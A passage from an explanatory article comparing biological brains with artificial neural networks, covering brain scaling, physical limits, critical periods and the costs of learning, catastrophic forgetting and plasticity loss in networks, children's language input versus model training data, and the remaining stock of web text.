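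Brain size may not cause even that small difference, since good childhood nutrition could raise both size and IQ. Men's brains are about 10% larger than women's on average, with little or no difference in average IQ. Breeding animals for brain size, as researchers have done with guppies, is a better test of cause and effect. The human studies also don't count neurons. According to *The uniqueness of the human brain*, people's cortical neuron counts can differ by a factor of two or more, but nobody has compared such counts with IQ in a large sample. Human brains span too narrow a range of sizes to show whether the benefit levels off.

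It isn't obvious why more neurons should improve reasoning and not just memory for facts. The blog post *Why Should Intelligence Be Related To Neuron Count?* speculates that small networks have to use the same neurons for many concepts, which then interfere with one another, while larger networks can keep concepts further apart and have more ways to represent a good solution. If this is why more neurons help, the same should be true of artificial networks, and the benefit should shrink as interference falls.

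### Brains grow more slowly than bodies

For about a century, biologists described the relation between brain and body mass as a power law. In *Co-evolutionary dynamics of mammalian brain and body size*, Venditti, Baker and Barton (2024) fitted data from 1,504 mammals and found that the same proportional increase in body mass comes with a smaller proportional increase in brain mass in larger animals. The exponent is about 44% lower for the largest mammals than for the smallest. If a tenfold increase in body mass came with a 4.5-fold increase in brain mass among shrews, it would come with only a 2.3-fold increase among whales.

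The same researchers found a similar curve in 1,182 birds. *Macroevolutionary brain scaling is a microevolutionary metaphenomenon* (Baker, Barton and Venditti, 2025) extended the analysis to 4,679 species, including fish and insects. A sperm whale's brain weighs about 7.8 kg. A straight power law predicts about 12 kg, and the curve predicts about 7 kg.

Baker calls the pattern a "curious ceiling" in *Brain size riddle solved as humans exceed evolutionary trend* (2024), the university's press release. Larger mammals still tend to have larger brains, so it isn't strictly a ceiling. The pattern also relates brain size to body size and doesn't measure ability. A whale's extra muscle and blubber may need little extra brain to run, in which case the pattern reflects low demand rather than an obstacle to larger brains.

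Nobody knows what causes the curve. To test whether the energy needs of a large brain could explain it, Venditti and colleagues added resting metabolic rates for 572 mammals to the analysis. Metabolic rate helped predict brain size, but the curve remained. It also remained when they added a measure of how directly brain regions connect in 104 species. In the later study, neuron numbers did not explain the curve either.

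Baker and colleagues traced the curve to differences within species. Within a species, bigger individuals tend to have bigger brains, but this tendency is weaker in large species than in small ones. After they accounted for this, they found no curve between species. The weaker tendency in large species still needs an explanation. Until someone finds one, the curve isn't evidence that wiring or energy stops brains from growing.

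### Physical limits, in brains and in computers

Neurons send signals along fibres called axons, and thicker axons carry signals faster. But doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use and speeds up the signal by only about 40%, Douglas Fox reports in Scientific American. Doubling the speed therefore takes about four times the width and four times the energy. Thin wires on a chip also slow signals, because they have more resistance, so designers use thicker wires for long routes. Between machines, the trade-off between thickness and speed largely disappears, because light crosses a kilometre of optical fibre in about five microseconds and a thicker fibre would not make it faster.

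Wiring also takes up space. If every unit in a network had its own line to every other, 1,000 units would need 999,000 lines and 2,000 units would need almost four million. Brains avoid this by connecting sparsely. Hofman estimates that each small module of human cortex connects to about a thousand others, so a signal can get from one module to any other in about two steps. Even so, white matter, which consists of long axons, takes up a larger share of the brain in primates with bigger brains. It fills 9% of a pygmy marmoset's brain and about 35% of a human's, and would fill half of a primate brain of 3,000 cubic centimetres, about twice the human size.

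The same arithmetic applies to data centres, where engineers also connect chips sparsely, through switches. An Nvidia H100, an AI chip released in 2022, can exchange about 900 billion bytes a second with chips in the same server, but only about 50 billion each way with other servers over a typical network link. In *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (2024), Ege Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph estimated that chips in three-month training runs would start to waste much of their capacity waiting for data at a size of around 10^28 arithmetic operations, and that runs above about 10^31 would be infeasible. Processing more examples at once, or building models with fewer and wider layers, could raise both figures. This is the clearest case of a limit on brains that also applies to machines, though at a very different scale.

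Computers are also limited by how fast they can move data, because a chip has to fetch a model's parameters from separate memory. Brains mostly lack this bottleneck because synapses, the contacts between neurons, both store much of what a brain has learned and process its signals. The H100 can do about 1,000 trillion operations a second but read only about 3.35 trillion bytes from memory, so its processors are idle some of the time unless it uses each byte for about 300 operations. Faster memory has eased this bottleneck but not removed it.

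Distance also causes delay. Signals take over 100 times longer to cross an elephant's brain than a honeybee's, and the fastest human axons take one to five milliseconds to cross the cortex. A large computer has longer delays than a brain relative to the speed of its parts. A neuron barely has time to fire once in five milliseconds, but a chip running at two billion cycles a second gets through 10,000 cycles in the five microseconds a signal takes to travel a kilometre of fibre. Engineers cope by giving the chips other work while data is on its way.

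Making neurons smaller would shorten the distances, but small neurons are noisy. Neurons produce signals by opening ion channels, protein valves that heat can also open at random. A thick axon has so many channels that a few accidental openings don't matter. In an axon 150 to 200 nanometres wide, a single accidental opening can set off a false signal. The thinnest axons in the brain probably produce about six false signals a second, and slightly thinner ones would produce more than 100. Simon Laughlin, whose group did the calculations, concludes that the cortex is close to the physical limit.

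Transistors, the switches in a chip, also get less reliable as they shrink. In 2011 Fox expected that at about 10 nanometres a single stray boron atom could make a transistor behave unpredictably. Chipmakers have since avoided much of that problem by adopting designs whose channels need little or no boron, though other problems remain. Evolution can't replace a basic component in this way, because every intermediate animal has to survive. Digital circuits also restore each signal to 0 or 1 at every step, so small errors don't build up. Noise still limits computers, but we can't work out where that limit lies from the limit on axons.

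Energy is the limit that people mention most often. Herculano-Houzel found that in six species, from mice to humans, a neuron uses about the same amount of energy regardless of its size, roughly 6 kilocalories a day per billion neurons. For the human brain's 86 billion neurons, that comes to 516 kilocalories a day, or 25 watts, about a quarter of the energy a person uses. An ape that added 60 billion neurons would need another 360 kilocalories a day, which could mean hours more feeding. Herculano-Houzel argues that cooking, which makes food quicker to eat and easier to digest, let our ancestors get this extra energy.

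A single H100 can draw 700 watts, as much as 28 human brains on this estimate. A company can run 100,000 of them, and the limit on adding more is money and electricity supply.

Blood cools the brain, and Hofman cites an analysis in which neither heat nor energy supply would limit the human brain's growth until it reached at least ten times its present size. Heat is a more pressing problem in data centres, because it restricts how densely engineers can pack the chips. Spacing them out makes cooling easier but lengthens the connections.

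Birth is the one limit with no real counterpart in machines, because a baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis, while engineers can build a data centre of any shape. Hofman doubts that birth limits human brain size, since much of the brain's growth could happen afterwards.

He does think there is a maximum, at about 3,500 cubic centimetres, or two to three times the present size. His model extends the pattern of cortex growth in living primates to larger brains. Beyond that size, the cortex and its wiring would start to crowd out the rest of the brain, and he expects processing power to fall. This limit applies to only one brain design, and the estimate is shaky because the model covers sizes far beyond any living primate and treats the space left for other structures as a sign of how well the whole brain works. Laughlin expects diminishing returns but no hard limit.

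### Why whales don't have more neurons

A whale could easily supply the energy for more neurons. A minke whale of 6.8 tonnes uses about 52,000 kilocalories a day, by the usual rule that resting energy use grows as the three-quarter power of body mass. To have as many cortical neurons as a person, it would need about 13 billion more than in the new count. Even if cortical neurons accounted for all of the human brain's energy use, the extra neurons would use about 420 kilocalories a day, less than 1% of the whale's total. This assumes that whale neurons use as much energy as ours. Yet whales, after some 50 million years of separate evolution, apparently have far fewer cortical neurons than we do.

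One explanation is that more neurons add little ability, which would be a reason to doubt that larger artificial networks will keep improving. Another is that more neurons would make a minke whale cleverer but wouldn't help it leave more offspring, because it feeds by swallowing shoals of small prey and has no hands to make tools with. In that case, whales would provide no evidence about scaling machines, because engineers can reward whatever ability they want.

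Whales may also be unable to add many neurons without growing a much heavier cortex, even if the extra neurons would be useful. Under the rule for non-primates, a cortex with five times as many neurons would be about 15 times as heavy, so the minke's would grow from 2 kg to about 31 kg. To avoid that, whales would have to evolve smaller neurons, as primates in effect did, and the necessary mutations may never have appeared. Extra neurons could also have drawbacks besides requiring more food. *Higher neuron densities in the cerebral cortex and larger cerebellums* suggests that dense, neuron-rich brains may shorten dolphins' dives compared with those of deep-diving whales.

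Biologists disagree about why whales evolved large brains. Marino, Connor and colleagues (2007), in *Cetaceans Have Complex Brains for Complex Cognition*, argue that the brains evolved for life in complicated societies. Sceptics such as Paul Manger think they evolved partly to produce heat, since water draws warmth from the body far faster than air. *Amplification of potential thermogenetic mechanisms in cetacean brains compared to artiodactyl brains* adds that whales and dolphins don't outperform other mammals in behavioural tests. If whales' brains are large partly to produce heat, their weight is a poor measure of how much selection favoured intelligence.

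If the count of 37 billion cortical neurons for pilot whales is correct, they have more than people do but no technology. This could again mean that extra neurons do little. But it could also mean that a clever animal can't build up technology without hands, fire or writing, or that tests designed for land animals miss what whales are good at.

Choosing between these explanations would first require reliable neuron counts for several species of dolphin. Researchers could then give the same problems to species with similar ways of life but different counts. If performance stopped rising among the species with the most neurons, on tasks hard enough to leave room for improvement, that would support diminishing returns. If it kept rising, researchers would next need to find out whether cleverer dolphins leave more surviving calves, which biologists could check in wild populations they have followed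 for decades. If they don't, selection isn't favouring the extra ability. If they do, and cleverness is heritable, something else must be holding neuron numbers down, such as the size of whale neurons or the disadvantage of shorter dives.

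## Development, critical periods and the cost of staying able to learn

A larger brain or network helps learning only while it can still change. Most adults can't pick up an accent as effortlessly as children do, and artificial networks can also become worse at learning as training goes on. If every learner became less able to change with age, there would be a limit to what each could learn, however much data it received. In brains, though, much of this loss comes from molecules that hold connections in place, and experimenters have made those connections easier to change.

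### A critical period in the visual cortex

A critical period is a stretch of development when experience changes a brain circuit permanently. *A Critical Look at Critical Periods* (Gorzek and Trachtenberg, 2025) distinguishes it from a sensitive period, when learning is easier than usual but later experience can still undo the result. Language involves both kinds of period. Adults can learn a new language, but people who don't hear certain speech sounds early in life permanently lose the ability to tell them apart.

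Biologists know most about the critical period in the primary visual cortex, where signals from the two eyes first meet on the same neurons. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel discovered it by closing one eye in kittens. In mice, it begins around day 20 after birth, about a week after the eyes open, according to *Otx2-PNN Interaction to Regulate Cortical Plasticity*. It peaks near day 28 and ends by day 35 to 40, and it lasts longer in cats and primates, according to *Comparative Neuroplasticity in Frontal‐ and Lateral‐Eyed Mammals With Induced‐Binocular Vision Dysfunction*. Keeping one eye shut during this period makes the cortex respond less to that eye and more to the other, but doing the same in an adult has little effect.

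*Dark Rearing Promotes the Recovery of Visual Cortical Responses* describes how, in cats, a closed eye loses sharpness of vision, the cells that relay its signals to the cortex shrink, and their axons withdraw from part of the cortex. Reopening the eye early enough restores much of the lost vision. In people the condition is called amblyopia, or lazy eye, and affects 2% to 3% of the population. Doctors treat it by patching the good eye, but this rarely works after age ten, or after the first year of life if the cause was a cataract present at birth.

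In the standard account, inhibitory neurons, which quieten their neighbours, help open the critical period. *Glial regulation of critical period plasticity* reports that benzodiazepines, which strengthen inhibition, make the period start early. The period may never start in mice that lack an enzyme for making GABA, the chemical that inhibitory neurons release.

Gorzek and Trachtenberg doubt that the critical period has an opening. Signals from the retina already shape the cortex before the eyes open, so on the standard account learning would have to stop at eye opening and resume a week later. They add that mice given the drugs used to start the period early don't develop normal binocular neurons. In their view, the cortex learns continuously from the beginning, and maturing inhibition fixes the results in place. The comparison with machines still holds, because it depends on the period closing,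 which they accept.

As a critical period closes, a mesh called the perineuronal net forms around a class of inhibitory neurons and makes connections harder to remodel. Synapses that bring signals into the cortex also lose much of their ability to change.

Researchers have reversed the closing of critical periods in several ways. Keeping adult rodents in the dark and then returning them to the light restores plasticity, even in mice 535 days old, according to *Light reintroduction after dark exposure reactivates plasticity in adults*. Some adults with amblyopia recover vision in the weak eye after losing the good one, and Fong, Duffy and colleagues (2021) investigated why in *Correction of amblyopia in cats and mice after the critical period*. Losing the good eye might merely stop it from suppressing the weak eye's signals, or it might let the weak eye's connections grow stronger. The improvement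 should last after the good eye starts working again only if those connections have strengthened.

Researchers kept one eye shut in mice from day 26 to day 47, which halved the cortex's response to that eye. They then injected the good eye once with tetrodotoxin, a nerve poison that silences the retina for about two days. The cortex's response to the weak eye rose to normal and stayed there for weeks after the good eye had recovered. Sewing the good eye shut for a week, the equivalent of patching it, improved the response only temporarily. The injections also produced lasting recovery in cats.

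Drugs have worked less well in people. *Fluoxetine does not enhance the effect of perceptual learning on visual function* (2018) reports that the antidepressant, which had restored plasticity in rats, did not improve the results of visual training in adults with amblyopia. *Durable recovery from amblyopia with donepezil* (2023) reports more promising results with a dementia drug.

An adult visual cortex stops changing because it is restrained, not because it has run out of capacity. This suggests that free change would do the animal some harm. Gorzek and Trachtenberg argue that permanence keeps perception consistent, because later areas of the cortex build on the output of the primary areas. However, the effects of bad early input also become permanent.

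### The price of better learning in flies, guppies and wasps

Selective breeding can make animals better at learning. This suggests that being good at learning has drawbacks, because otherwise natural selection should already have made animals about as good at it as they can be. In *Experimental evolution of learning ability in fruit flies* (2002), Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki let flies lay eggs on orange and pineapple jelly, one of which contained bitter quinine. Hours later they offered the flies both jellies without quinine, and bred the next generation from the eggs laid on the jelly that had never been bitter. Within 20 generations, the selected flies learned faster and remembered longer than unselected ones.

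In *A fitness cost of learning ability in Drosophila melanogaster* (2003), Mery and Kawecki found that larvae from the lines selected for better learning competed less well when food was short. *Learning ability and longevity* (2008), by Burger, Kolß and colleagues, found that adults from the selected lines lived 15% shorter lives on average, though they developed at the normal rate. It also found that flies bred for long life learned almost 40% worse when young. *Reduced learning ability as a consequence of evolutionary adaptation to nutritional stress* (2008) found that flies adapted to poor food had become worse learners. The trade-off appeared under selection for learning, for long life and for survival on poor food, so it is unlikely to be peculiar to one set of flies.

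Those flies were worse off whether or not they had anything to learn. Mery and Kawecki (2004), in *An operating cost of learning in Drosophila melanogaster*, tested whether using the ability did further harm. For 24 days they taught flies to avoid pineapple one day and orange the next. From about day 12, flies from the good-learning lines laid fewer eggs than their untaught relatives, while poor learners were unaffected. The decline was clear in only two of the five good-learning lines. By the end, egg-laying had fallen most in the lines that still learned well, and the lines that had kept up their egg-laying had become worse learners. Mery and Kawecki suggest that memory may use energy that would otherwise go into eggs, or that old lessons interfere with new ones until a fly distrusts both fruits.

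Guppies are the best-known vertebrate case. In *Artificial Selection on Relative Brain Size in the Guppy*, Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) split each of three separate populations into a large-brained and a small-brained line. Because they couldn't weigh a living fish's brain, they let pairs breed first, then weighed the parents' brains and kept the offspring of those with the largest and smallest. After two generations, brain size relative to body size differed by 9% between the lines. Large-brained females did better on a test that required them to tell two symbols from four. But guts were about 20% smaller in large-brained males and 8% smaller in large-brained females, and the large-brained lines had about 19% fewer young in their first broods.

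In *Large brains, short life*, Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and Kolm (2019) then kept fish from these lines in individual tanks with plenty of food until they died. The large-brained fish lived 1,044 days on average and the small-brained ones 1,274, and the difference appeared in all three replicates. Large-brained young also grow more slowly. However, the tanks had no predators, and large-brained females survive better than small-brained ones when predators are present, so whether a bigger brain benefits a fish overall depends on where it lives.

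Better learners also have trouble abandoning what they have learned. Boussard, Buechel and colleagues (2020), in *Brain size does not predict learning strategies*, taught 96 female guppies that food lay under a disc of one colour, then switched the colour ten times. Large-brained fish learned each new rule faster than small-brained fish, but in nine of the ten switches they made more errors on the first trial, apparently because they remembered the old rule better. Neither group got better at switching. Accuracy fell from 93% before the first switch to 63% at the end of the last in small-brained fish, and from 98% to 68% in large-brained fish, with 50% expected from guessing. *The quick are the dead* found that pheasants that were slow to reverse a learned association lived longer in the wild.

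Not every experiment has found a clear cost. *What are the costs of learning?* (Liefting, Rohmann and colleagues, 2019) describes breeding four lines of parasitic wasps for their ability to associate a colour with food. After ten generations their score had risen from 23 to 34 on a scale where 100 is perfect, with no clear loss of lifespan or fertility. Their estimated death rate was 22% higher than that of the control lines, but the margin of error ran from 12% lower to 69% higher, so the experiment could have missed a cost as large as the one found in flies. The anthropologist Leslie Aiello told National Geographic, in *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains*, that she was wary of extending the guppy result to other species.

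These experiments also didn't directly test critical periods in the visual cortex, since the breeders selected for quick learning or large brains and none selected for a longer critical period. The results show that learning ability can have biological drawbacks, but they only indirectly support the idea that brains close their critical periods to avoid them.

### Stiffening and forgetting in artificial networks

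Alessandro Achille, Matteo Rovere and Stefano Soatto repeated the closed-eye experiment on a neural network in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks* (2019). They trained an image classifier on blurred photographs, then switched to sharp ones and kept training until its performance levelled off. If the blur ended within the first 40 or so passes through the data, the network recovered almost completely. If it lasted for 140 passes, the final error was over 18%, compared with about 6.4% for a network trained only on sharp photographs. Turning the early photographs upside down did no lasting harm, presumably because the network could still learn edges and textures from them.

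This period closed because the network had learned features early on that suited blurred images, and gradient descent didn't lead from those to better ones. No molecular brake was involved. An engineer can simply train a new network on sharp images from the start.

Networks have the opposite problem too. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network to add one to a number and then to add two, and it rapidly lost the first skill. Both skills used the same parameters, and training on the second changed them without regard to the first. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. In *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2017), James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind reduced it by adding a penalty to the loss on the new task:

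Total loss = new-task loss + (λ/2) × Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ is a parameter, θᵢ* is its value after the old task, Fᵢ measures how much the old task depends on it, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Each parameter behaves as if a spring tied it to its old value. Moving a parameter with Fᵢ = 100 adds a hundred times as much to the penalty as moving one with Fᵢ = 1 by the same distance, so training mostly changes parameters that matter little to the old task. The penalty plays roughly the same role as perineuronal nets, and after enough tasks few parameters remain free to change.

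A neural network can lose its ability to learn new tasks even when it doesn't have to remember old ones. Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues showed this in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024). They trained a network to tell two kinds of image apart, then another two, and so on for thousands of pairs. They tested it only on the current pair, so forgetting earlier pairs didn't lower its score. Accuracy still fell from 89% on an early pair to 77% by the 2,000th, about what a network with a single layer achieves. Many units had come to output zero for every input, and others had become near-duplicates.

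Their remedy, continual backpropagation, replaces a few units during training. The program scores each unit by how active it is and how strongly later units depend on it. At every step it resets a tiny fraction of the units, those with the lowest scores, to random starting values. At a rate of one in 10,000, a layer of 1,000 units would have one unit reset every ten steps. A new unit starts with no influence on the output, and the program protects it from being reset again for a while so that it has time to become useful. With this change the network stayed accurate over thousands of pairs. The method supplies the fresh variation that Erden and Faltings found missing from gradient descent.

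These results are older and come from networks far smaller than current language models. In large models, damage to old knowledge has been the more pressing problem. Jacob Springer and colleagues reported in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) that a model with a billion parameters did over 2% worse after fine-tuning when it had been pretrained on 3 trillion tokens instead of 2.3 trillion. The same change to the parameters did more harm in the longer-trained model, which made it fragile rather than resistant to change like an adult cortex.

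Several groups have since reduced forgetting by changing less of the model. Jessy Lin and colleagues, in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), gave a model a large bank of memory slots and updated only the slots it used much more for the new facts than for ordinary text. Ordinary fine-tuning cut the model's score on an older set of questions by 89%. Updating only the selected slots cut it by 11%, and the model learned the new facts equally well.

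How much a model forgets also depends on where its training examples come from. Idan Shenfeld, Jyothish Pari and Pulkit Agrawal found in *RL's Razor* (2025) that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than imitation of worked examples, even when both reach the same skill on the new task. Reinforcement learning starts from answers the model already gives, so it tends to settle on a solution close to its old behaviour. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), by Shenfeld and colleagues, describes a way to get a similar benefit from worked examples. One copy of the model sees an example and acts as teacher, and a second copy learns to match it while producing its own answers. A single model learned several skills in succession this way without losing the earlier ones.

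Reopening a critical period in a mouse takes darkness or a nerve poison, whereas engineers can restore some of a large model's ability to learn by changing a setting. They usually lower the learning rate towards zero as pretraining ends, so the last steps hardly change the parameters. In *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024), Adam Ibrahim and colleagues raised the rate again and mixed a little of the old data, often about 5%, into the new. Models of up to 10 billion parameters then roughly matched models trained from scratch on both data sets.

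### Which of the costs a machine shares

Learning uses energy in machines as well. For each token, training takes about three times as much arithmetic as running the model, because of backpropagation, and common methods need around eight times the memory per parameter. Fixing a model's parameters before release therefore saves a lot of computation and memory. But training doesn't shorten the model's life or shrink some other organ, and one copy can do the learning for all the others, whereas every guppy has to grow its own brain.

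Time to maturity matters even less for a model. A young animal has to eat and avoid predators while it learns, and slow growth prolongs the danger. A model in training faces no such danger, and the previous model can stay in use until the new one is ready. The delay costs the developer money, and the developer may also lose a lead over competitors.

Overwriting old skills is the only drawback of staying able to learn that machines share in full, because it comes from storing many skills in the same connections. An engineer can limit the damage by saving the parameters before each round of training and restoring them if something breaks, which no animal can do. But restoring them also discards what the model just learned. Keeping both the old skills and the new ones requires mixing old data into the training, storing new knowledge separately, or retraining from scratch on everything.

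Training a new network from scratch on all the data avoids both loss of plasticity and forgetting, and the total compute depends on how often the developer does it. Suppose data arrives in equal batches and compute is proportional to the data used. Retraining after each of 100 batches takes 1 + 2 + … + 100, or 5,050, batches' worth of compute, while a learner that never forgot would need 100. If the developer retrains only when the data has doubled, the total stays below twice the compute of the latest run. Larger models need more compute, but with this schedule, loss of plasticity in a single network doesn't limit how much a series of networks can learn.

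The series is weak between restarts, when a model has to make do with what it learns while in use. A robot in a changing workplace can't wait for the data to double, and a developer may have no right to keep the private records that a hospital's model learns from. Text in the prompt or in saved notes can partly compensate without changing any parameters.

Freezing a machine learning model can be useful for much the same reason that Gorzek and Trachtenberg think the cortex fixes its first visual areas. Companies build software around a model's behaviour and test that behaviour for safety, and further changes to the model can break the software and invalidate the tests. A developer might therefore freeze a model even if it could safely go on learning.

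## Training data for children, genomes and machines

Even a network that stays able to learn needs data. Language models train on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and developers may soon run short of it. Children learn to talk from a tiny fraction as much, but they inherit a brain shaped by evolution and learn from more than words.

### How many words a child needs

In *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, the psychologist Michael Frank (2023) estimates that a child hears at most about a million words a month, or 60 million by age five. Children who grow up around less talk may hear a tenth of that. A 20-year-old who reads two or three books a week may have taken in 400 million words. In *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) cite studies in which children processed grammar much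 as adults do by age five, after about 50 million words.

Meta trained Llama 3, a language model from 2024, on 15 trillion tokens. A token corresponds to about 0.8 English words, according to Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, so that is 12 trillion words:

| Learner | Words | How many times more Llama 3 had |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year-old who hears little speech | 6 million | 2 million |
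| Five-year-old who hears a lot | 60 million | 200,000 |
| 20-year-old who reads a lot | 400 million | 30,000 |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 400 billion | 30 |
| Llama 3 (2024) | 12 trillion | 1 |

A person who hears a million words a month would need a million years to hear as many words as Llama 3's training data contains. *Brains over Bots*, from the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, gives 92,000 years for ChatGPT, which is consistent with a training set of about a trillion words.

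These ratios exaggerate the gap, because the models also learned law, chemistry, programming and dozens of languages. It is fairer to train a model on about as many words as a child receives and test only its grammar. Researchers have done this since 2023 in a yearly contest, the BabyLM challenge. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) sets the limits for the latest round at 10 million words in one track and 100 million in another.

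The usual test, BLiMP, contains 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar. A model passes an item if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability. Guessing scores 50%, and individual people score about 90%. Bazin and colleagues report that the best entry, GPT-BERT, scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. Ten times as much text removed about a quarter of the errors. If errors kept falling at that rate, a model would need over a billion words to match a person, roughly 25 times what a five-year-old has heard. Two scores are weak evidence for such a projection, but they suggest that the gap for basic grammar is far smaller than the table implies.

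The models do worse on constructions that are rare in the speech children hear. According to Bazin and colleagues, small models barely beat chance at forming questions, and increasing the training text from 10 million to 50 million words didn't help. *The Limitations of Large Language Models for Understanding Human Language and Cognition* notes that children can form basic questions by age two.

The contest's recent rules also let models go through the text ten times, whereas a child hears most sentences once. A model in the larger track can therefore read a billion words in total. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) points out that the rules don't limit computing power either.

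### What children have besides words

Frank offers three explanations for children's efficiency, which could all be partly right: evolution has prepared their brains, they can see and touch what people talk about, and they take part in conversations. Brains may also have a better learning rule.

Children receive more data through their senses than through words. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, estimated in 2024 that a four-year-old's eyes have sent the brain about 10^15 bytes, some 50 times as much data as the largest language models were trained on. But blind children get none of this visual data and still learn to talk with at most modest delays. Vision may help, but it can't be the main reason children need so few words.

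Wai Keen Vong, Brenden Lake and colleagues tested how much a network could learn from one child's experience in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*. A boy called Sam wore a head camera for 61 hours between the ages of six and 25 months, about 1% of his waking time. The researchers paired 600,000 video frames with 37,500 things people said to or near him, according to MIT Technology Review's *This baby with a head camera helped teach an AI* (2024). Training moved the network's representations of a picture and a phrase closer together if the two had occurred at the same time, and further apart if they hadn't.

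The researchers then gave the network a word and four pictures to choose from, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Fyles (2024) reports in *AI learns its first words (and helps explain how humans acquire language)* that the network picked the right picture 62% of the time when the pictures came from Sam's footage and 35% of the time when they came from elsewhere. So a network can link some words to objects without built-in knowledge of language, but most of what this one learned didn't carry over to unfamiliar pictures.

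According to *EgoBabyVLM* (Lin, Rust and colleagues, 2026), today's models are much worse than children at learning from this kind of video, in which people often talk about things that are out of view. More footage may help show why. *The First 1,000 Days (1kD) Project* (2026) recorded 17 infants at home for 12 to 14 hours a day over a median of 944 days, about 200 times as many hours per home as Sam's camera captured.

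The evidence on conversation is mixed. Bazin and colleagues found no consistent benefit across studies from training models on speech addressed to children, though such training should help if models learned as children do. They also cite research on the Tsimane, a people in Bolivia whose adults rarely speak directly to small children. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) reports that neither dialogue nor reinforcement learning inspired by child development was enough to make a small model communicate well.

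Choosing what to learn may matter more than being spoken to. Digital Trends' *Scientists made robots curious like toddlers* describes an experiment in which simulated robots learned to follow commands such as "push left magenta dumbbell". Robots that also received a reward for finding things that challenged their expectations learned in about half the time. But the language was tiny, and a twofold speedup wouldn't close even the smaller gap in grammar.

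It is hard to test whether brains have a better learning rule, because nobody can give a brain and a network the same starting point. But a trained network can also learn quickly. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games whose rules the player has to discover. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that this 2026 model needed fewer actions than OpenAI's human baseline on 96% of the levels. The model could draw on its training, much as an adult trying a new game draws on a lifetime of experience. The remaining difference between brains and networks is therefore mostly in how much data each needs before it can learn this quickly.

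### The genome bottleneck

Children start with whatever evolution has built in. In Nicaragua, deaf children who met at new schools from the late 1970s created a sign language with a more regular grammar than anything their teachers had shown them. Something in the children must have supplied part of that structure, although it needn't be specific to language.

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *A critique of pure learning* (2019) that much animal behaviour is innate, and that whatever is innate must be encoded in the genome. The human genome has about three billion base pairs, which at two bits each hold about six billion bits, or 750 megabytes.

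A human brain has at least 10^14 synapses. Identifying the neuron each synapse connects to takes about 36 bits, since 2^36 is close to the number of neurons, so a full wiring list would take 3.6 × 10^15 bits. That is 600,000 times the capacity of the whole genome. The genome can therefore contain only rules for growing a brain, such as which types of cell should connect, and the same rules must apply many times over. By contrast, the genome of the worm *C. elegans* could hold a full wiring list. The worm has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, so the list would take only about 63,000 bits, and its genome holds 200 million. The worm's wiring is nearly the same in every individual.

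Zador, Sergey Shuvaev and colleagues imitated the bottleneck in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024). They gave every unit in a neural network a binary label. A much smaller network, which stood in for the genome, took the labels of two units and produced the strength of the connection between them. For example, two fully connected layers of 1,000 units each have a million connections between them. Ten bits are enough to label each unit in a layer, so the small network needs 20 inputs. With 50 units in its middle layer, it has about 1,100 parameters, which determine the strengths of all million connections.

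The researchers trained the small network to produce large ones that worked immediately. They compressed several standard networks by factors of hundreds or more, and some of the compressed networks performed almost as well before any training as the originals did after it. On harder problems, the compressed networks were also better at learning related tasks, apparently because the small network had room to encode only general features.

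Adam Gaier and David Ha went further in *Weight Agnostic Neural Networks* (2019), searching for wiring diagrams that work even when every connection has the same strength. One network recognised about 92% of handwritten digits when that shared strength was well chosen. Both experiments show that a short description can encode a useful skill, but the tasks were simple compared with language.

### Whether evolution counts as pretraining

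If evolution is a form of pretraining, as Griffiths suggests, a child's 50 million words are only the last stage of a much longer training process. Hernandez-Garcia (2020), in *Rethinking supervised learning*, takes the same view and adds that human learning is less flexible than people assume. For example, people are bad at recognising upside-down faces, which they rarely see.

Comparing evolution to a language model's pretraining is misleading about what a child inherits. Pretraining fills a model's parameters with facts and vocabulary. A baby inherits no words, since any healthy baby can learn any language, and writing is only about 5,000 years old. The whole genome can hold as much information as 375 million 16-bit parameters, which would be a tiny model by current standards. Selection may have added only a few bits of that information in each generation.

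Evolution's contribution to a child's learning looks more like the work of engineers than like training data. Engineers choose a network's layout, its learning rule and what counts as success, but nobody counts their decades of research as part of the model's training data. Likewise, our ancestors' experience should not count as part of the child's. If the advantage children inherit fits into 750 megabytes, a description of what machines need to learn as efficiently may be quite short, although finding it can still take a very long search.

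### How much text is left

Villalobos and colleagues, most of them at the research group Epoch AI, estimated when developers would run out of public text written by people. They used the size of Google's index and the average length of a page to estimate that the indexed web holds about 510 trillion tokens. They assumed that 10% to 40% of this text is good enough to train on, and that training on that part repeatedly can be worth as much as having three to five times more text. A quarter of the indexed web, multiplied by three, is about 380 trillion tokens. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?* gives the usable stock as roughly 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

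Training sets had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, the 15 trillion tokens of 2024 become 207 trillion in 2027 and 498 trillion in 2028. Villalobos and colleagues also allowed for slower growth in computing power, and forecast that a single training run would use the whole stock between 2026 and 2032, most likely in 2028. If developers train small models on extra text to make them cheaper to run, this would happen about a year earlier.

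The first year of that range is nearly over. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) states that developers have already used up the high-quality public text. This is consistent with the forecast, because carefully filtered collections are far smaller than the total stock. Investors are treating good data as scarce. 姚 (2026) reports in *大模型竞争进入下半场* that Snorkel AI, which used to sell tools for labelling data, now sells finished training sets and is valued at over $3.5 billion.

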